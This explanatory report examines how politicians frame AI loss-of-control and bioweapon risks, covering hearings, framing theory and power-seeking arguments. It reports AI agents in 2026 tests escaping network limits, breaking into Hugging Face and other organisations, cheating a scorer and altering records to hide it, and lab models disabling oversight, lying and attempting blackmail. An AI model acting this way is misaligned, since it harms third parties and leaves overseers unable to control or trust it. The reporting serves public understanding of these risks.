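# How elected officials describe catastrophic AI risk: loss of human control and engineered pathogens

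## The two dangers and what it means to frame them

Since 2023, elected officials in the United States and elsewhere have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Two dangers recur in their warnings, an AI system escaping human control and somebody using AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Governments recorded both dangers in a joint declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The declaration named misuse and problems of control among the risks of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The summit also led to a regular scientific review. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the review's second edition, produced with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Much of what follows about the evidence comes from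 that report.

Speakers tend to call these risks "catastrophic" or "existential." A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or comparable damage, which several laws quantify in deaths or dollars. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing power over its own future. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors would still control humanity's future.

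### How people could lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. It can happen without anyone intending harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system that is capable enough to undermine control, tends to use that capability harmfully, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

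The propensity puzzles newcomers, who wonder why a program would work against the people who built it. The usual answer is misalignment, meaning that the system's goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions on its own) to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

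A missed coin harms nobody, but a far more capable system pursuing the wrong goal could be dangerous. People who noticed would try to stop it, so concealing its behaviour or resisting shutdown would help it achieve that goal. Laboratory tests have produced crude versions of this. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they had done. How much damage such behaviour could do depends on where people deploy the system. An agent with a cloud computing account and permission to run code has more ways to cause harm than a customer-service chatbot.

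In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents kept failing at long tasks and losing track of their progress. That judgement now needs at least some qualification. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted in its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, that no human directed the individual steps. Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that all three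 conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

Whether the Hugging Face break-in was itself a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel uses the term wherever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which was a fair description of the situation for a few days in July. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop these agents. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was using the looser sense when he told a conference that such events are already happening, in remarks that the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. Two politicians can therefore disagree about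 whether loss of control has ever occurred and both be accurate, because they are using different definitions.

### How a person could misuse AI to make a pathogen

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with the help of AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, where the user has the bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI does. Making an AI system perfectly obedient therefore doesn't prevent misuse, because the system would also obey a terrorist.

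When politicians mention misuse alongside loss of control, it usually involves an engineered pathogen, a disease-causing organism or virus that people have deliberately designed or altered. AI could contribute in two ways.

A general chatbot could advise someone trying to make a biological weapon by gathering scattered information, explaining it to a non-specialist and helping work out why an experiment failed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That score is striking, but it comes from a written test, and an attacker would still have to get equipment and regulated materials and then carry out difficult work by hand. A more relevant measure is uplift, which is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Early studies found little or no uplift, and most of their results were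 not statistically significant. A later study found substantial uplift, but it used stand-in tasks and a model with its safeguards off. The studies had small samples, their participants may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested quickly went out of date. A decisive experiment would have people attempt the real task, which could break the law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitutes.

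AI could also design pathogens. Specialised tools trained on biological data instead of general text can propose new proteins or even whole genomes. Researchers have used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people. Many computer-generated designs fail when tested. However, Bengio and colleagues report that of 375 such tools one team surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards.

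The two routes are starting to merge, because a general AI agent can now operate a specialist design tool for a user who couldn't do so alone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a statement from that April in which experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that progress in tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. It is still disputed whether this would mainly help novices or help trained biologists work faster, which matters when a speaker says "anyone".

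The two dangers need different defences because the actors differ. To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious ones, restrict the riskiest functions to vetted users and protect the model from theft. Much of the protection can also come from outside AI. Synthesis screening, for instance, checks orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger, so it would work even against an attacker who had never used a chatbot.

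Vetting customers does little against a misaligned system, which can go wrong even when the customer means well. The developer has to improve the training and, in case that fails, treat the AI like an employee who may not be trustworthy, with limited access and constant monitoring, as Shah and colleagues suggest. Some of these measures help with both dangers, but others can reduce one while increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper, points out that the techniques that make a powerful system follow human instructions also make it possible to use that system for a bad purpose.

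The two categories can overlap. A misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to smuggle it out of the company that built it, or a person might instruct an AI to escape its controls. But most political warnings fall fairly clearly into one category, and that category determines which evidence could support them.

### What it means to frame a danger

A legislator with thirty seconds to speak can convey almost none of this, so she has to choose what to include. In *Framing*, the political scientist Robert Entman (1993) gave the standard account of that choice. He wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them stand out in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was American news about the Cold War, in which reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems,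 traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

Selection can change people's choices even when the facts stay fixed. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average. Described that way, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same choice in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies), only 22% did.

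Two invented sentences can test whether the four parts fit warnings about AI. The first is about loss of control: "Reckless companies are racing to build machines that nobody will be able to switch off, and Congress should halt the work until they can prove it is safe." The second is about misuse: "With a chatbot's help, a lone terrorist could soon start a pandemic, so every firm that sells custom DNA must check who is buying."

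| Part of the frame | Loss-of-control warning | Misuse warning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines that nobody can switch off | A pandemic that one person starts |
| Cause | Companies in a race | A terrorist with a chatbot |
| Moral judgement | The companies are "reckless" | Unstated, but packed into "terrorist" |
| Remedy | Congress halts the work until there is proof of safety | DNA sellers check their customers |

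The scheme works, with some strain in the third row, where two honest readers might disagree about how much judgement a noun carries. (A real warning may also leave a row empty. Entman did not require all four, and a politician who says only that machines may soon outsmart us has offered a problem and nothing else.)

The table also shows a difference in who gets the blame. In the loss-of-control sentence, the machine would do the damage, but the blame has to fall on someone else, here the companies, because nobody can shame or prosecute a program. In the misuse sentence, the person who does the damage is also the culprit, and the company that built the chatbot isn't mentioned. A speaker could include it by saying, "AI companies are handing a weapons tutor to anyone with a credit card." The danger would be the same, but checking DNA orders would then seem like a solution to a different problem.

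A speaker's omissions can matter as much as what the speaker says. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the UN panel's preliminary report for relying on a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the humans responsible for it. That objection concerns the "cause" row. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, raise an objection about the "problem" row. They argue that researchers marginalize bias, surveillance and other present harms when they define AI safety as the prevention of future catastrophes. Both of the invented sentences marginalize present harms in the same way.

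Sociologists who study protest movements divide framing a little differently. Benford and Snow's *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000) builds on their 1988 scheme and separates diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why the listener should act). Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of parliamentary speech about AI and work, uses the first two. Diagnosis covers most of Entman's first three parts, and prognosis matches his remedy. Motivation has no counterpart in his list, which is the main reason to use both schemes.

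Benford and Snow add that the diagnosis tends to narrow the range of remedies that seem reasonable, as the weapons-tutor sentence did. They also draw on Benford's research on the American campaign for nuclear disarmament, which found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. The activists kept going by appealing to duty. A politician who tells voters that a machine may end the human race also risks leaving them frightened and idle.

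### Cues, salience and borrowed words

A frame gives people a way to think about an issue, but they often rely on an elite cue instead. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted politician or party that people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. For example, a voter who has never thought about AI may support a bill on it because her party's senator does, without having heard any arguments. One speech usually delivers both a frame and a cue, so a change of opinion afterwards does not show which of them caused it.

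Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. But he also reported that several scholars, including the political scientist John Zaller, believed most people know too little about most political questions to resist the frame they are given.

Scholars use "salience" in two senses. Entman uses it to describe information that a writer has made noticeable or memorable. In the study of elections, it means how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might wipe out humanity and still vote based on the price of groceries. Salience in the electoral sense determines whether a legislator has anything to gain from raising the subject.

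Elected officials answer to voters and can pass laws, but their warnings are easy to confuse with those of appointed officials, company heads and scientists. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, is an appointed commissioner. She said in October 2026 that the EU's existing AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to the news agency Report, relaying Reuters in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Company heads speak about products they sell, and six firms had by then signed a voluntary White House accord on safety with no formal means of enforcement. The roughly 400 scientists who called for an international body responded in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. Some people hold two positions at once, such as Kanishka Narayan, a British minister who is also an elected member of parliament. He wrote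 a foreword to the review by Bengio and colleagues, but it discusses security, opportunity and growth without mentioning extinction or pathogens, so it isn't evidence that he shares the review's warnings about catastrophic risks.

Politicians often borrow from scientists and executives, which can make support look broader than it is. For example, Bengio chairs the international review, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the October letter. Many other experts took part in each, but a senator who cited all three as separate authorities would be counting Bengio three times.

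## How American politicians describe losing control of AI

American politicians mostly borrowed their first warnings about runaway AI from other people. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also signed. The statement does not specify how AI could cause extinction. Politicians could therefore cite it to invoke the signatories' authority without committing to a particular cause, and listeners could imagine AI escaping human control or an engineered pathogen.

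Two weeks earlier, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, and Altman then said that the industry might do significant harm to the world. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman, rather than the senators, described loss of control concretely. He proposed a licensing agency that might, for example, test whether a model could copy itself and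 escape.

### Members of Congress find their own words

By June 2025, some members of Congress could describe the danger without a chief executive's help. At a House hearing on why the United States must lead China in AI, members discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the mental work a person can.

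Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a fictional clip he described as showing a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. One observer said the clip came from The Matrix, but the blogger thezvi, who worked through a video of the session in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, says it did not. Krishnamoorthi then cited a story that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before the company released AGI. He said that nobody should release such a system, whether American or Chinese, until they know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill to require this.

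*Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" at a hearing. She said the testimony of Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, had made this clear. She asked him whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent machine actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her questions were unusual because most of the hearing rested on the assumption that the danger was China building superintelligence first. If Tokuda is right, a country could win that race and still lose control of what it had built. Beall didn't get to answer because she had used up her time on other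 subjects.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, cited a test scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and research in which scientists had built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. He asked whether he should worry about an AI using his bank information against him. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said no, because the company looks for such behaviour and publishes what it finds. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied, "but thank you for your answer." His doubt was reasonable, because publishing a test result does not by itself fix the problem.

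Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focused more on how people could lose control of AI. He said that nobody writes a modern AI system's rules one by one, that the system in effect writes them itself, and that such systems would soon do their own research and development. Clark answered that you wouldn't want an AI that can blackmail people to design its successor. When Moran asked which line the Chinese must not cross, Beall named AI research done by AI. Moran's description is the least dramatic of these politicians' accounts and probably the closest to what worries researchers, since a system that improves itself could do so faster than people can check it.

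Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them, and that anybody who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. But he also warned that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and he asked whether safety would mean moving more slowly. Clark compared safety features to seat belts, which help to sell cars. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken, said too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. Johnson saw reasons both to hurry and to be careful, and the hearing did not settle which should take priority.

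Both accounts of the hearing come from writers who want Congress to take AGI more seriously, so they highlighted the moments that pleased them. Even so, thezvi thought most of the session was about beating China.

Ten months later, in April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met with executives and academics for a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports worries about fake pornography, energy use and federal workers who feed sensitive data to chatbots. Many members also worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company was limiting to selected customers because of its skill at hacking. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might defy its operators by refusing to let American forces take lethal action because it had concluded that doing so was immoral.

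Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in racing ahead "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to act, and pictured the house on fire in ten years. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know far more about how the models work. Neither Crane nor Atkinson could point to a case of people losing control of an AI system outside a laboratory exercise.

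### What the agents did in 2026

Three months later, politicians had one, or something like one. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of it. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and had relaxed their safeguards to do so. It intended the agents in most of these tests to work separately and without internet access. The agents got onto the internet, set up an unauthorized shared message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's monitoring detected this on July 19, and the next day its investigators linked it to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already disclosed.

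OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

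People have interpreted this unusual motive in opposite ways. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models hadn't known they were hacking and were only completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, makes that innocent interpretation harder to defend. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorized. Another recognized that the test did not cover Hugging Face and paused, but a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The agents were pursuing the test, but at least some of them had recognized that they were going beyond what anyone had asked for.

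According to Greenblatt's summary, agents tried to disguise their cheating and alter records of what they had done, but they seemed to be trying mostly to deceive the scorer, and only rarely humans. OpenAI's agreement with the outside team limited its work to the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between July 7 and 13, and excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic made a disclosure, reporting at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, also named Meta when he wrote to three AI chief executives in August. The Decoder reported that METR knew of Anthropic agents that had escaped their test environments to cheat,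 and had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR asked companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

### Did the systems "escape"?

Sanders wrote in that letter that OpenAI had lost control of a model and that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control", as quoted in Common Dreams' *It Is Not Too Late to Avoid Disaster*. His comparison of the Anthropic and Meta cases to OpenAI's is the weak part of this claim.

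Sanders's verb, "escape," fits in its ordinary sense, because OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past barriers put up to hold them. The company cut off their access in early July and rebuilt the system they had been exploiting, but the agents found another way out within days.

A misconfigured test is a different matter, because the people running it made the first mistake. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and the setup lets it reach a real one, the model may be doing more or less what they asked, against a target they didn't intend. That is dangerous for the organisations attacked, whoever is at fault, but it is poor evidence that the model was defying anybody. To show that it was, an investigator would need evidence that the model had some sign the target was real and carried on.

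Sanders could fairly answer that control also means knowing what a system is doing. Anthropic disclosed some of its breaches more than three months after they happened. If nobody noticed them earlier, nobody could have stopped them, even if the model would have followed an instruction to stop.

The length of the escape matters as well. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on July 19 and afterwards locked away the main model. Under the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, this wasn't a loss of control. OpenAI nevertheless described it as a "warning shot", and as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". A company has reasons to play down its own accidents, so the admission carries some weight. (It also has a product to sell, and a frightening model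 is a capable one. But a firm that wanted to advertise could surely find a less embarrassing way than breaking into a neighbour's servers.)

Sanders has changed how he describes the loss of control. In August he described it as something that had already happened. In September he said that company leaders acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control", according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). By November he was saying that AI's creators fear it "could soon escape". He may have meant particular models in August and the technology as a whole in November, but a listener who heard only one of these statements would get a different idea of whether AI had already escaped control, depending on which one they heard.

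Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in September that "powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs". OpenAI's account of the break-in describes agents that used the company's systems to get into other people's. It does not describe a model copying itself to somewhere OpenAI couldn't switch it off, which is what some listeners will picture.

### Coxon's resignation

A resignation, rather than the incidents, set off the largest wave of warnings. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

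In his thread, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces at length, Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel locked in a race because they believe no one else will behave responsibly. He also thought that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

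Colleagues still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic has no plan yet. Samuel Marks, who leads other safety research there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. Few politicians repeated Hubinger's qualification. According to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he stressed that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was worried about future superintelligent systems that can improve themselves.

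Members of Congress reacted within a day. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on the television programme The View that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning, and he called AI a "catastrophic risk". He also recalled asking Elon Musk on his podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity, to which Musk replied 10 to 20%. Lieu described Coxon's post as exhibit number 739 in the case for his bill to require a kill switch.

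Until then, Sanders had been one of the few members of Congress to raise the alarm consistently. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens were now calling for urgent action, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans. The new voices included Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who wanted Congress to convene a special session on AI, and Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat who wanted it to act "with urgency" but did not say how. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Greg Landsman of Ohio thought the problem was easier than the national debt because everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation.

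Moran was calmer than the newcomers, although he had asked a pointed question about self-improving AI in 2025 and had joined Lieu on the kill-switch bill. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for deliberate and prudent policymaking. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and complained that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly so that staff would not have to learn about AI. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

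Congress reacted more strongly after Coxon's resignation than after the break-in. Nobody has shown that the resignation alone caused this, since OpenAI had published its findings only two weeks before and the two stories overlapped. But Coxon was a named person with a simple story who had given up his equity to tell it, which politicians could not get from an account of 1,200 agents trying to fool a scorer. He had also said outright that the result might be human extinction, which nobody could conclude from the Hugging Face reports.

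### Hawley's investigation

Hawley connected the incident and the resignation. On September 9, he wrote to Altman as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management and opened an investigation. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he asked 16 questions, demanded documents, and gave OpenAI until October 1 to respond. He called the company's conduct "reckless" because it had not taken more drastic action once its researchers learned that agents had gone rogue.

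Hawley's letter is the most detailed attempt by an American politician to tie the warning to a specific event, and some of its objections are reasonable. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* quotes his complaint that the outside investigators had no way to query the model behind 95% of the attack activity. He also objected that OpenAI had redacted important details about the model.

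Hawley's claim of evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests go on is less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. But OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the security incident of July 5 did not understand what the agents had been doing. The METR and Redwood team did not determine when the company became aware. Some staff may have known what the decision-makers did not, and Hawley's questions might establish whether that was negligence or something worse.

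He also attributed one researcher's estimate to three people. In a letter on Senate letterhead, he wrote that three Anthropic researchers had said publicly that there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. In the accounts by IBTimes Australia and Common Dreams, that figure is Hubinger's. Coxon and Marks said that extinction could happen, but neither account reports them giving odds.

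On the day Hawley's investigation became public, the Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they need to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesman replied to both senators that the incident was an important moment for AI safety and that the company had already investigated it and published a detailed report. The reply didn't really address Van Hollen's request for an outside assessment.

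In late November, politicians again cited insiders, after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly fear that their most powerful models cannot be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the politicians' responses. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said people inside the companies were sounding the alarm, compared AI with nuclear weapons, and called for safeguards and independent examiners. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the risks were imminent and "the alarm is nearly universal". Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI development immediately. The employees were less united than these statements implied. Of the more than two dozen people who spoke to Axios, some wanted companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problem was technical and fixable.

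The same week, Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. He may have meant control of their own lives as much as control of AI, and the word is useful to politicians partly because it covers both.

### Is the underlying argument any good?

Coxon and Hubinger fear systems much more capable than the Hugging Face agents, which they did not claim had come close to killing anyone. Justifying that fear requires an argument about how such systems would behave. The usual argument is that they would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, written before the break-in, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has yet made that case well enough.

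He works from a version of the argument by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher. In this version, it will become possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and people will have strong incentives to build them. Making these systems safe will be much harder than making them look safe enough to use. Some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people until humanity has no power left, which would be an existential catastrophe. The steps about unsafe systems rely on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will seek them.

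Thorstad accepts that power is useful but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI would cause human extinction, the argument must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent defeat of humanity to get it. That is a far stronger claim than that power is useful, and he thinks people often slide from one to the other.

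Defenders of the argument point to systems that have learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad grants that such mistakes will continue, but says the examples mostly involve very simple systems and that language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

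Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical defence of this idea in 2021. In a simple example, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, each with several places to stand. Each outcome has a value, and the agent chooses the highest. If shutdown is worth 3, the best spot in the left room 2 and the best in the right room 1, the agent will shut itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a spot in either room, the agent will go to that spot instead. Because there is only one way to be shut down and several ways to stay on, most ways of shuffling the values produce an agent that avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues take this as a reason to expect that agents will tend to keep their options open and gather power.

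Thorstad replies that counting the possible shuffles is weak evidence of which values a real agent will have. There are many more crimes he could commit against an old lady than kindnesses he could do her, yet he would rather help her across the street than rob her. That isn't luck, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn shaped what he prefers. Training might do the same for an AI. He also points out that if the single "off" state were replaced with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same arithmetic would imply that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. So either the danger is very easy to fix, or the arithmetic is a bad guide to what agents do.

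The Hugging Face incident bears on the rest of his case because it shows what agents did. OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it happened although no one had proved that it must. The incident also weakens the reassurance Thorstad draws from GPT-4o, because a model that gives the right moral answer in conversation may still act otherwise in the middle of a hard task, as did the agent that called its own attack arguably unauthorized.

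Thorstad can still say that the agents robbed a bank and did not try to take over the country. Their goal was to pass a test. Nothing in the findings suggests that they would have accepted the ruin of humanity to pass it, and he says nobody has justified the step from one to the other. Hubinger's remark that current models pose relatively little risk does not justify that step either.

How much this matters depends on what a politician is asking for. The case for Kelly's independent examiners and Van Hollen's federal access doesn't require a theory of power-seeking. OpenAI took days to trace a break-in to its own agents, and that is reason enough to want outside checks. Sanders's proposed halt to advanced development is a much bigger demand, and justifying it takes the forecast as well as the incidents.

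## How American politicians describe AI-assisted bioweapons

The warning about bioweapons also depends on a forecast, but this one included dates. On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May. He said AI could soon enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns with senators in March. But Amodei was building the technology he warned about, and his company had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts.

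Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by when he expected them. He said bias and misinformation were already present. Systems that escape control and threaten humanity were a long-term risk, which he conceded might sound like science fiction. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the "medium-term" risks, two to three years away, when people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology.

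He said that some steps in making a biological weapon take knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of 2023 could supply some of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that the tools of 2025 or 2026 would supply all of it. In writing, he added that this would happen only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. He left that condition out of his opening statement (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*) but returned to it at the end of the hearing. He only outlined his evidence and offered senators a private briefing. That is a sensible way to handle information about weapons, but it meant that the public could not check his evidence.

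### What the senators made of it

Blumenthal, who was again chairing the hearing, turned a warning about misuse into one about loss of control. Amodei had described people using AI to make weapons. Blumenthal said superhuman AI made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own" or decide by itself to poison Washington's water supply. He told the witnesses that they had described such dangers in their testimony.

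Blumenthal also changed the date, saying all the witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei separated the two risks again in his reply, putting biological risks two to three years away and truly autonomous systems some time after that, though maybe not long after. Bengio, testifying beside him, said superhuman AI could take a few years or a couple of decades. Blumenthal was combining concerns he had heard from the witnesses, since Bengio and Russell had both come to talk about losing control of AI. He also asked a good practical question about whether the law should require the people who test models for biological dangers to be experts. He understood that one company had used graduate students.

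Hawley said little about AI-assisted bioweapons. He listed his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security, and said the true nightmare was AI controlled by one, two or three corporations. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid data workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about faked election videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and country music.

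Reuters nevertheless reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm, with a focus on biological attack. Bipartisan alarm about AI bioweapons emerged in the Senate only a little later. Reuters also quoted Hawley's call for safeguards that would make AI good for the American people, but in the transcript that remark is about whether ordinary Americans or the biggest companies will gain from AI.

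Amodei asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips, require companies to pass safety tests before releasing powerful models, and pay for research on how to run those tests. He acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and said this might be necessary. He did not mention the companies that sell DNA, and he later endorsed a very different remedy.

### An early dissent

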